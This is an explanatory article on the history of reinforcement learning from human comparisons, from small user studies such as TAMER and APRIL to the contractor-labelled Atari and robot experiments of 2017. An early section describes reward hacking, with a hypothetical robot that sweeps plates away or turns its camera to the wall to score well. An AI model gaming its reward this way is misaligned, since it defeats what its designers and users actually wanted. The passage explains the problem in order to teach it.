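# From laboratory user studies to hired raters in learning rewards from human comparisons

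## What does a program learn from a comparison, and who can supply one?

Learning rewards from human comparisons is a way of training a machine. People look at two samples of its behaviour and say which is better, and a program works out a scoring rule that fits many such answers. The machine then practises until its behaviour scores well under that rule. This method is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022.

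Until about 2017, the comparisons came mostly from a few participants in an experiment, or from the researchers themselves, working with a robot or a small simulation. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at first together with DeepMind, used paid raters with written instructions. The raters first judged video games and simulated robots, then summaries of text, and then the answers of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow users' requests. The basic mathematics changed little in those years, but the people, their instructions and their relation to the researchers changed a great deal. It is not obvious whether the reason was concern for safety or engineering convenience.

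### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and training searches for the policy that gets the most total reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It gets one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random, but after many attempts it settles on something like "on when the room is below 70, off otherwise". The designer wrote only the reward, and the thermostat learned the rule from it.

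That designer had an easy case, because a thermometer measures the goal directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder case of a robot that should clean a table. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean. Suppose the designer gives the robot more reward when its camera sees fewer objects on the table. The robot can then earn the maximum reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor or pointing the camera at the wall. The designer can add penalties for breaking plates and moving the camera, but each penalty addresses only a trick that somebody thought of. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted.

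A second difficulty is that a reward given only when the whole table is clean may come so rarely that the robot learns nothing from it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for touching a plate. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these extra rewards create another problem, because they are given for behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself. An agent may keep collecting them and never finish the job.

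A person could instead show the robot what to do, but only if they can do the task with the robot's body, which is hopeless when the robot has many joints and looks nothing like a human. A learner that copies its teacher also struggles to become better than the teacher. A person could give every reward by hand, but modern systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. Comparisons require much less from a person. Someone who could neither operate the robot nor define "clean" in terms of its sensors can still watch two attempts and say which one went better.

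### How a comparison becomes a score

The procedure has three parts, which can run at the same time. The policy acts while the system records it. A person watches two short clips from the recordings and picks the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score the clips people pick higher than the ones they reject. The policy then trains on those scores as it would on a reward written by a designer. With a language model, the person compares two answers to the same request, and the reward model usually gives each answer a single score, rather than scoring every moment as it does with a robot's clip.

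The reward model needs some rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write R₁ for the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the moments of the first clip, and R₂ for the same sum over the second. The probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

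Suppose the robot lifts a plate into the sink in the first clip, and the rewards sum to 2. In the second clip it pushes the plate around, and the rewards sum to 1. The formula divides e² (about 7.39) by e² + e¹ (about 10.11), which gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. Equal sums would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the way to test a reward model is therefore to hold back some comparisons and see how many it predicts correctly. It is a mistake to read the model's scores as absolute amounts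 of quality.

Once the person chooses a clip, training measures how badly the model predicted that choice. This measure is called the loss, and here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. If the person picks the first clip, to which the model gave 73%, the loss is about 0.31. If the person picks the second, to which it gave 27%, the loss is about 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and adjusts them more when the answer was less expected. With an illustrative step size of one half, the expected answer moves the sums from 2 and 1 to about 2.13 and 0.87, which raises the prediction for the first clip to 78%. The unexpected answer moves them to about 1.63 and 1.37, which lowers the prediction to 57%. The first clip still scores higher after one unexpected answer, but a few more would reverse the order.

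This is slightly simplified. The reward model is a neural network that computes a score from a clip's contents rather than storing a separate number for each clip, so correcting the scores of these two clips also changes the scores of similar ones. This makes the method practical, because people can judge a small sample and the model can use what it learned from them to score the far larger number of moments that nobody watches.

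Hesitation and error can help a program learn how much better one clip is than another. If people always picked the better clip, their answers would reveal only the order of the clips. People who sometimes err on close calls reveal more, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, because they err more often when the gap is smaller. But raters also press the wrong key or look away, and such slips do not become rarer when one clip is far better. The plain formula predicts almost no errors at large gaps, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. In the example, this would lower the prediction from 73% to 71%.

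### Comparing and scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people often make smaller errors when comparing two items than when scoring them. They acknowledge that a mark out of a hundred can take a hundred values, while a choice between two items supplies a single bit, and that marks can also be sorted into an order. Comparisons would therefore add nothing to marks if people compared items by silently scoring each and subtracting. But they argue that comparing is a separate act of judgment with its own errors.

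The main reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores is calibration. One rater may give 70 to work that another gives 50, and the same rater may be generous in the morning and strict by the afternoon. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a work on judging Chinese paintings, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that an average of several people's marks mixes the quality of the work with each person's habits in using the scale. In a comparison, a strict rater is strict towards both items, so the strictness cancels out. Scoring is harder still when raters are judging a policy in training. They mark a single clip against an unspoken baseline, often their idea of how the policy usually performs, and that changes as the policy improves. When they see two clips, each serves as the baseline for the other. Christiano and colleagues gave consistency as their main motive for asking for comparisons.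 *Is It All Relative?*, an article in a psychology journal, similarly argues that judgments such as ratings of employees' performance can be more accurate when they refer explicitly to other people.

Comparisons are not always better than scores. In the statistical model that Shah and colleagues analyse, the average squared error under scoring is dσ²/n, where d is the number of items, n the number of judgments and σ the typical size of a rater's error. Their bounds for comparisons depend on d and n in the same way, but with different constants. Comparing is therefore better only if its errors are small enough to make up for the smaller amount of information in each answer. Comparisons also give only relative values, which matters to somebody who wants to know whether a painting is good, not just better than another. Zhao and colleagues set an absolute scale using marks for the paintings on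 which their experts agreed. Training a policy usually doesn't require an absolute scale, only which behaviour scores higher and by how much.

Some researchers also question the psychological premise. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) argue that the idea that humans are better at comparing than at judging absolutely needs examining, and they observe that comparative judgement has spread into high-stakes school testing with relatively little research behind it. A comparison may also measure something different from a rating of a single answer. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which collected judgments of language models' answers in several formats, suggests that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together than when they see one alone. Kaufmann and colleagues draw on psychological research to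 raise a stronger worry, that people partly construct their preferences as they are asked about them. If so, it matters a good deal who asks, whom they ask and how they word the question.

### User studies and rater pipelines

The formula contains no term for the person making the comparison, so a comparison from the robot's owner enters it in the same way as one from a stranger paid by the hour. But comparisons can be collected in very different ways. In a user study, researchers recruit participants, usually in small numbers and in person, to teach or judge a system. In a rater pipeline, an organisation hires people to make comparisons, instructs them, checks their work and passes their labels on for training.

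The main difference between study participants and hired raters is whose preference counts. A participant teaching a household robot may be teaching it her own taste, which she cannot be wrong about. A rater stands in for somebody else, such as a researcher with a goal in mind or the future users of a product, and can misjudge what that person wants. Lambert lists whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values as an open question. Participants who disagree may simply want different robots, and a researcher can train a reward model for each of them. When raters disagree, their labels usually train the same reward model, which has to treat the conflict as noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and short of time, so two reasonable raters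 may differ without either being careless.

When participants judge by their own taste, researchers try to work out what criterion they are using. In a pipeline with hired raters, someone has to write the criterion down before the first comparison. The contractors of 2017 were given a sentence or two per task. Lambert describes the instructions that buyers and suppliers of labels agree on today as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

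Systems also differ in whether a person must be present while the machine learns. In some early systems, the agent learned only while a human trainer was watching and responding. A reward model reduces this dependence because it continues to supply rewards after the person has left. As Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF, the agent does not wait for the human, and the human need not be present all the time. How much of the time people must be available depends on when the comparisons are collected. Under live collection, people compare the policy's latest behaviour while it trains, so somebody has to be available throughout the run, if not at every step. Under batch collection, they label a large set first and can leave before the policy starts to train. However, the policy changes as it learns and may start to do things that no one saw in the first batch.

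The purpose of collecting comparisons shapes how many people are needed and what they are paid for. A user study can use a few people because it often tests whether the method works for people like them. Any payment is for taking part, and an odd or confused answer is itself a finding. The managers of a training pipeline pay for labels and need enough people to produce them at the pace of training. They regard an odd answer as a defect and may want to catch and remove it.

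These features do not always occur together. Shah and colleagues recruited 100 people for each of their experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The researchers wanted to know how people judge, as in a user study, but the participants were strangers doing piecework online.

### Three workforces called "crowdsourced"

The word "crowdsourced" can refer to three quite different workforces, though it suggests a website of that sort. The smallest is a contractor team, a few people who repeatedly do the same kind of work for the same researchers. Christiano and colleagues relied on contractors for most of their human labels and thanked four of them by name in the acknowledgements. In a team that small, a researcher can notice that someone is working at an unusual pace or has misunderstood a task, and can talk to them.

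A crowd managed by a vendor is larger, and its raters communicate with the researchers through the vendor rather than directly. The vendor recruits and schedules the raters, and the research team buys labels under a contract. In Lambert's account, a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early batches serve largely to settle what the buyer wants, and the buyer expects to discard more of them than of later ones. Buyers need to book work in scarce specialities, such as mathematics, weeks ahead.

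On an open crowd marketplace, nobody assembles a team. The best-known example was Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Kauffman, who worked there full-time, explains in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that "requesters" posted tasks and approved workers chose which to do. At one time, more than 500,000 people had signed up, for surveys and content moderation as well as AI training. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* reported that Amazon had set the closure for 30 September 2026. A worker on such a site might do ten comparisons for a requester and never come back, so the task page had to include everything the requester wanted the worker to understand.

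## How were preferences gathered before 2017?

In most studies before 2017, the person teaching the machine sat at a keyboard and watched a single agent, often for less than half an hour. Many pressed one key to approve of what the agent had just done and another to disapprove, without ever making a comparison. The researchers wanted to know whether people who couldn't program could teach a machine this way. Comparisons between whole attempts at a task entered reinforcement learning around 2011, though a short program sometimes made them in place of a human expert.

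### Approval at the press of a key

Researchers who had people train software by pressing a button took the idea from animal training. A dog trainer first rewards a rough approximation of a trick, then gradually requires closer ones, a method the psychologist B.F. Skinner called shaping. The simplest way to apply this to reinforcement learning is to let a person set the reward with key presses, which the algorithm treats like numbers from a designer's reward formula.

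Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether human rewards are suited to reinforcement learning by having people with no special training teach a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, people gave more positive than negative feedback overall, and they changed how they rewarded the robot as they came to understand it. This feedback suited an ordinary algorithm poorly, because easy praise along the way can lead it to prolong the task, just as a designer's extra rewards can, and because it assumes that the same behaviour always earns the same reward. The researchers concluded that a robot should make its intentions visible, for example by looking towards what it is about to act on, so that its teacher understands it sooner.

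Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, used the key presses differently. In their system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a press is a mark for the agent's latest action, and the program learns to predict the marks. Write **f** for a list of numbers describing a situation and a possible action, and **w** for a list of weights, one for each of those numbers. The predicted approval is the weighted sum **w**·**f**. When the trainer gives feedback h, the program updates the weights by

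$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,(h - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{f}$$

where α is a small step size. Suppose one press of the approval key counts as 1 and the program had predicted 0.2. The error is 0.8, and the weights shift so that similar moves get a higher prediction next time. The agent then simply takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before pressing the key, so their system, TAMER, does not add up future approval the way a reinforcement learner adds up future reward. When the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

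Fast tasks need one more step, because a person can't judge each action as it happens. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before it, which covers roughly three actions.

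### A session with the Tetris player

In Knox and Stone's studies, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group did not know how to program. Knox and Stone published their instructions to participants, so a reader can follow someone from outside computer science through a session.

The experimenter reads the task aloud. The participant will train an agent to play Tetris, which should take about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the real run. She must wait until the agent has placed a piece before judging the placement, which she can do while the next piece is falling. She presses "p" if she likes the placement and "n" if she does not. She can press the key several times if she feels strongly, or press nothing at all. If the game is too fast or too slow, she can ask the experimenter to change the speed.

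After a first practice period to get used to the keys, the experimenter reads the participant two pieces of advice. If the agent has a habit she dislikes, she should punish anything connected with it. If it never does something she wants, she can be stricter in general until the wanted move appears, and then reward it heavily. She then practises for as long as she likes, with a new agent if she asks, and says when she is ready for the run that counts, which lasts ten games. Nobody tells her how the agent learns or which features of the board it uses.

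By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Most participants stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent play any better, and most agents then played with a fixed policy. The closest comparable program that learned without a teacher cleared about 5 lines in its third game and needed 120 games to reach 50. Human teaching made learning much faster but did not produce the best final player, since other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

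There was also a prize for the best-trained agent, a choice of Russian vodka or a dinner at the experimenter's expense. The invitation to AI students and researchers said that people from outside computer science were competing too, but "probably can't put up a fight". In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the fifteen with one, or marginally better. Four people are too few to establish much, but the result counts against the idea that only specialists can train an agent.

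The Mountain Car sessions were more demanding. Participants first drove the car themselves to learn what a nearly perfect run looked like. According to the instructions, one of the main dangers to the experiment was that trainers would decide an agent was good enough when it could be much better. Each participant trained three agents for up to twenty trips each, then watched each agent at high speed for fifty more trips to check that it never got stuck.

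Both tasks had a score, and Knox and Stone told their participants to train for it. This let the researchers grade the result, but it also meant the participants were teaching a goal someone else had chosen, much as hired raters did later.

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues looked for a way to let amputees tune their own powered artificial arms. These arms respond to electrical signals from the user's muscles, and adjusting them usually takes a specialist. The researchers recorded muscle signals from one able-bodied person, in two sessions of about five minutes on different days, while that person repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back. They trained the controller on one recording and tested it on the other. During training, a user watched a simulated arm with the correct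 posture drawn over it and pressed keys to reward or punish its movements.

After less than ten minutes of this, the simulated elbow and wrist kept to their target angles for most of the time on both recordings. However, no amputee took part, and the user judged whether the arm matched a posture the researchers had drawn. Pilarski and colleagues give zipping up a new backpack as an example of what an amputee might want to teach, but the experiment doesn't show whether a person could teach a goal that exists only in their head.

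### Comparing whole attempts

Knox and Stone suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. Comparisons reduce this inconsistency, among others.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came to comparisons from a different problem, controlling robot swarms. The goal concerns the swarm as a whole, so an expert can neither demonstrate it nor say what reward a single robot should get. In their 2011 method, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The robot then revises its estimate of what the expert wants and looks for a new policy to show. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for choosing which policy to show next, to save the expert time.

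The program describes an attempt **u** by the share of time the robot spent in each of a number of situations, and values it at **w**·**u**, where **w** is a list of unknown weights. After a few answers, many different weights still fit everything the expert has said. For each candidate attempt, the program asks how good the better of the two attempts, the candidate and the current best, would be on average over those weights:

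$$\text{EUS}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\max(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u},\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Suppose two sets of weights remain, equally likely, and the current best attempt is worth 3 under both. A safe candidate worth 3.5 under both scores 3.5. A risky candidate worth 5 under the first and 1 under the second scores 4, the average of 5 and 3, because the program can keep the old best if the expert dislikes the new one. The program therefore shows the expert the risky candidate, which at worst uses up one of the expert's answers. Computing this average exactly is impractical for real policies, so APRIL uses an approximation.

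Akrour and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a patient's drug dose over twelve months. In both, the method matched, after about fifteen comparisons, one that had started from an expert's full demonstration of the task.

In these tests, a rule took the place of the expert. It preferred whichever treatment left the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end, and whichever car reached the top soonest or came closest to it. Akrour and colleagues said they used a rule to make the tests reproducible. Such answers are synthetic labels, supplied by a program that knows the true score. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, whose 2012 work on learning from comparisons of trajectories is another ancestor of RLHF, also used simulated answers. These experiments can show how much a correct answer helps the algorithm,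 but not whether people give correct answers, because a program doesn't make the mistakes people make when they are tired or misread the screen. Akrour and colleagues left the question of how well their method handles wrong rankings to future work.

Other researchers did ask people. In 2014, Christian Daniel and colleagues taught a robot to grasp objects. They asked a human expert about only some of the robot's attempts and scored the others with a learned reward function. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. Comparisons suit driving well because a recording of someone driving shows how they drive, which may differ from how they want to be driven. Comparisons can also cover situations that rarely occur on the road, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

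Participants compared two versions of a short traffic scene that differed only in how the car under study behaved. The program scored each version on five features that the researchers had written by hand: keeping away from the edge of the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding a collision. Only the weights of these features were unknown. The program used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the probability of each answer, and after every answer it lowered the probability it assigned to weights that had predicted that answer badly.

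The program also generated the questions. It looked for a pair of scenes that split the remaining sets of weights as evenly as possible, so that either answer would rule out many of them. If there were 1,024 candidate sets, and every question split them in half and every answer was right, ten questions would leave just one. Real questions rarely split so evenly and people make mistakes, but the calculation shows why a robot that chooses its questions well can learn from only a few.

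Sadigh and colleagues tested their method on both a simulated user and real people. To find out whether composing questions helped, they had an ideal simulated user answer according to weights they had fixed, so they knew the right weights. Their method got closer to those weights than either a method that did not choose its questions for their value or one that picked questions from a ready-made set. With real people, there were no known weights to compare against. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes how each user answered ten questions, starting from a reference set of weights. The user then rated three driving styles on a seven-point scale: one that followed the weights learned from that user's answers, one that followed a slightly altered version, and one that followed a heavily altered version.

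Users tended to prefer the driving that came from the learned weights. But most of them got very similar weights, so the study did not show that people could use the method to fit a car's driving to their own taste. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limits of the features and the simulator. That is plausible, because nearly everyone wants a car to stay on the road and avoid other cars, so such features leave little room for disagreement. The common starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers can change the weights only by a limited amount.

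### Robot teaching on the web

By then some researchers were gathering feedback from many people instead of from one person at one machine. Charles Isbell and colleagues had already built Cobot, a software agent that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, and adjusted its behaviour in response to rewards from many of the members. In robotics, Jain, Das and colleagues put robot videos on a public website for *PlanIt* (2014), following an earlier crowdsourcing experiment by Michael Chung and colleagues.

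Jain and colleagues worked out which paths people prefer a robot to take from labels on single behaviours rather than from comparisons. Visitors to a website, who needed no expertise, watched videos of a simulated robot and marked stretches of each one as good, neutral or bad. The 2,500 videos, most of them shorter than fifteen seconds, showed the robot moving through 122 living rooms and bedrooms where people were watching television, talking or working. A visitor might mark the moment when the robot passed between a person and the television as bad.

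Jain and colleagues used a web page to reach many more people and rooms. Demonstrating a task to a robot, or repeatedly correcting its path, takes time and usually requires the robot itself, so researchers had been learning from a few people in a few rooms. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the labels from the web page are weak and noisy. A visitor who marks a stretch of the robot's path as bad does not say why, and if three people are watching television, it may be unclear whose view the robot blocked. The program therefore estimated which activity each label was probably about and adjusted its 30 parameters to fit.

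The researchers took pairs of paths that users had scored differently and counted how often the program put them in the wrong order. Guessing gets about half of them wrong. In living rooms, the program got 17% of pairs wrong after training on bedrooms, while a hand-written rule that counted interruptions got 23% wrong. The advantage was less clear in bedrooms, where the program got 27% wrong after training on living rooms and 32% wrong after training on other bedrooms, compared with 30% for the rule. These differences are within the margin of error. The program made fewer errors as more users gave feedback, which supports collecting feedback from a crowd. In a trial with a real robot, the robot blocked the view of somebody watching football when it took the shortest path, but not when it used the program.

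PlanIt resembled later rater pipelines in several ways. The people were strangers to the researchers, they judged recordings, and their labels trained a single model of average preferences, whereas each participant in Sadigh's study got her own set of weights. But PlanIt relied on volunteers, and its three-way choice needed little explanation, so nobody had to write long instructions or check the work of a hired team.

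### Why a few answers were enough

These systems needed little feedback mainly because their designers had already decided much of what the systems would otherwise have had to learn. Sadigh's program had five unknown weights. TAMER used a simple weighted sum over features that Knox and Stone had chosen, and even PlanIt, with its thousands of videos, had only 30 parameters. When a researcher has already decided that lane-keeping and speed matter, a person's answers only have to settle how much each one matters. But the program cannot learn a preference about anything the researcher left out. If it has no feature for braking, it cannot learn that a passenger dislikes sharp braking. APRIL is a partial exception because it grouped the robot's sensor readings into situations automatically, but its test problems were small.

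Each answer also took a lot of time. In APRIL, the expert was supposed to watch an entire attempt, which in Mountain Car could last 1,000 steps, and then supply one bit of information. Akrour and colleagues noticed that an expert may like or dislike an attempt because of one part of it, and suggested that future systems learn from fragments. Two years later, visitors to PlanIt were marking fragments. Christiano and colleagues named the use of short clips as one difference between their work and Akrour's.

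Some systems also needed the teacher to be present. A TAMER agent could keep playing after its trainer left, but it stopped learning, because it already chose whichever move had the highest predicted approval and had nothing further to practise. The agent in APRIL had to wait for a verdict after every demonstration. In both cases, how much the agent could learn depended on how long someone was willing to sit with it. By contrast, visitors to PlanIt could label a recording at any time, without a robot waiting for their answer.

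The small numbers were often a goal as well as a limitation. Akrour and colleagues measured success by how few answers their program needed, and Sadigh and colleagues by how quickly theirs found the right weights. These measures make sense if the teacher is a busy specialist, or the owner of a household robot who will not answer hundreds of questions before it does a chore.

### What user studies measure, before and after 2017

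These studies recorded things that would matter little to someone buying labels, because the participants were part of what the researchers wanted to understand. Thomaz and colleagues studied how people teach. Knox and Stone reported results separately for trainers with different backgrounds, and for the five best and five worst trainers in Mountain Car. The best trainers' agents consistently beat a standard learning program that had no teacher, while the worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than a version of that program tuned for longer training. An average over all nineteen trainers would have hidden how much the results depended on the teacher. Sadigh asked users whether they liked the resulting behaviour, which correct predictions of their answers do not guarantee. A reward model can predict a person's choices between two bad drivers very well and still produce driving that nobody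 likes.

Robotics researchers continued to run such studies after 2017, and several addressed problems that the earlier ones had exposed. Because Sadigh's users had ended up with such similar weights, one group used a neural network to learn additional features from each user's answers. Another group found that a question chosen only to reduce the robot's uncertainty can be very hard to answer, for instance when the two behaviours look almost the same. Their robot chose questions by weighing how much it would learn from a correct answer against how confidently the person could give one. Researchers have also measured workload, and in one experiment, asking people which features of a behaviour mattered to them did not significantly increase their effort.

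The studies are still small. PrefCLM, a system from 2024, uses several language models to compare robot behaviours in place of a person. Its developers tested it with ten people, measuring how satisfied they were and whether the robot adapted to each of them. Algorithms that learn from comparisons assume a particular statistical model of how people choose, and researchers have usually tried to improve that model. Experiments published in 2026 instead change how researchers ask people for their preferences, to see whether the answers can come closer to the model.

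## What did the 2017 Atari and simulated-robot experiments change?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks to move simulated robots and to play Atari video games from screen images. Earlier systems had learned a handful of weights for features that a researcher had chosen. In the Atari games nobody chose the features, so the reward model had to learn both what mattered and how much from people's answers. An Atari policy also needs thousands of hours of play to become good, far more than anyone can watch. The researchers therefore needed many more answers than a user study usually collects, and each answer had to be quick.

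### Three processes at once

The 2017 system trained the policy, collected a person's comparisons and refitted the reward model at the same time, without pausing any of the three for the others. The policy's reward therefore changed during training as new comparisons arrived.

The reward model starts with no answers to learn from, so people first compared clips of an untrained policy acting more or less at random. They made a quarter of the comparisons for each robot task this way, and 500 for each Atari game. In the Atari games, the researchers also trained the reward model on these answers before the policy began to learn, because a policy that starts out on a meaningless reward may learn bad behavior that later training never corrects.

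The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for the games. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. Above a certain length, the time they took to compare clips grew in proportion to clip length, and Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in that range. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame.

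*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the labelling screen for the game Qbert. The screen had four buttons: "left is better", "right is better", "tie" and "can't tell". For a tie, training pushed the reward model's prediction towards 50%. The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

The researchers also removed other clues to the goal. Simulations often end an attempt when the robot falls over, and the policy can learn from this that falling is bad, so the researchers removed these endings. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black patch. The robots' official reward had included a penalty for using too much force at the joints, which the researchers dropped because someone watching a video can't see force.

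### Which pairs to show, and when

To choose pairs, the system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, for example, at least one will be badly wrong whichever clip the person picks, and the answer will help to correct it. If all three give it a 50% chance, the system is unlikely to show the pair, because the predictions are the same.

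This rule is much cruder than APRIL's, which estimated how much an answer would improve the result. Christiano and colleagues found that in some tasks their rule did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dropped it because it did no better than random choice and made the reward model slower to update. More recent selection methods have also had trouble with real people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that, on labels from a crowd, none of the methods it tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Choosing questions well was important when a participant answered only ten, but it probably contributed little to the success of the 2017 experiments.

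The timing of the questions mattered more. The reward model has to be reasonably good early on, but it also has to keep up with a policy that reaches new situations as it improves. The researchers therefore asked many questions at first and then fewer and fewer. For the robots, the rate of labelling was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

where T is the number of frames the policy has played. After 2 million frames the rate is half what it was at the start, and after 18 million it is a tenth. The Atari schedule fell more slowly, with 5 million in place of 2 million. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones would have enough influence.

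Assuming that 10% of answers were random also limited the effect of a single mistake. If P is the plain prediction that the first clip will win, Ibarz and colleagues write the corrected prediction as 0.9P + 0.05, because half of the random answers would favour the first clip anyway. The corrected prediction stays between 5% and 95%, however large the gap between the two clips. Suppose the plain prediction is 99.9% and the person presses the wrong key. Without the correction, the loss is about 6.9, and training would distort the scores to fit the mistake. The correction reduces the loss to about 3.0, which is close to the maximum for any single answer.

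### Contractors on a timetable

Contractors signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet. They could start up to ten minutes early or late for a robot task, and up to thirty for an Atari game. If the server ran out of clips, they were to wait a minute and refresh the page. If this lasted more than a couple of minutes, they were to message "Tom" on Slack, presumably co-author Tom Brown. The average comparison took them three to five seconds, and a run needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

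The experiments used contractors rather than an anonymous crowd that can work at any hour. Because the label rate was supposed to fall as the policy trained, a late answer was about a different policy. When one contractor departed from the usual schedule in the Hopper task, the one-legged robot's progress became irregular. Several contractors might label the same Atari run, each at an uneven pace, so the answers could cluster around a few situations in the game. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a better pipeline for outsourcing labels would solve this. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that experiments with synthetic labels cannot reveal such problems, because a program answers immediately.

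Contractors did most of the labelling, but not all of it:

| Task | Who compared the clips | Human comparisons | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Ant, Pendulum, Double pendulum | Contractors | 700 per task | True reward |
| Reacher, Cheetah | An author | 700 per task | True reward |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | Game score |
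| Backflip | Authors | 900 | Watching videos |
| Running on one leg | Authors | 800 | Watching videos |
| Keeping level with other cars | Authors | About 1,300 | Watching videos |

An author labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, which hardly affects the conclusions. Authors also taught all three new behaviours, which matters more. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert could be enough, and gave the backflip as an example, but according to the paper the backflip was learned from the authors' own feedback. It therefore shows that someone who knows the system well can teach it a goal that has no score, but not that a non-expert can.

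Some researchers now say more explicitly who gave the feedback. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people who were not authors each made 50 comparisons per task for two robot-arm tasks. But many of the papers that Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed did not include this information.

### How well the policies learned

On the benchmark tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared policies trained on human comparisons with policies trained on synthetic labels and policies trained directly on the true reward. They averaged the synthetic-label results over five runs for each robot and three for each game, but did only one run per task with human labels. Reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs with the same settings, so a small difference on a single task may be due to luck.

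On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward function assigns reward to whatever usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful signals earlier than it would from the true reward.

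Labels from people worked much better than synthetic labels on Ant, a four-legged robot. The researchers told the contractors to look first for a robot standing upright, and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less helpful. Since the researchers wrote the instruction, the Ant result is evidence that they described the task better in a sentence than in a formula, and not necessarily that contractors have good instincts about walking.

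The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the uneven pace of labelling might explain the shortfall, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

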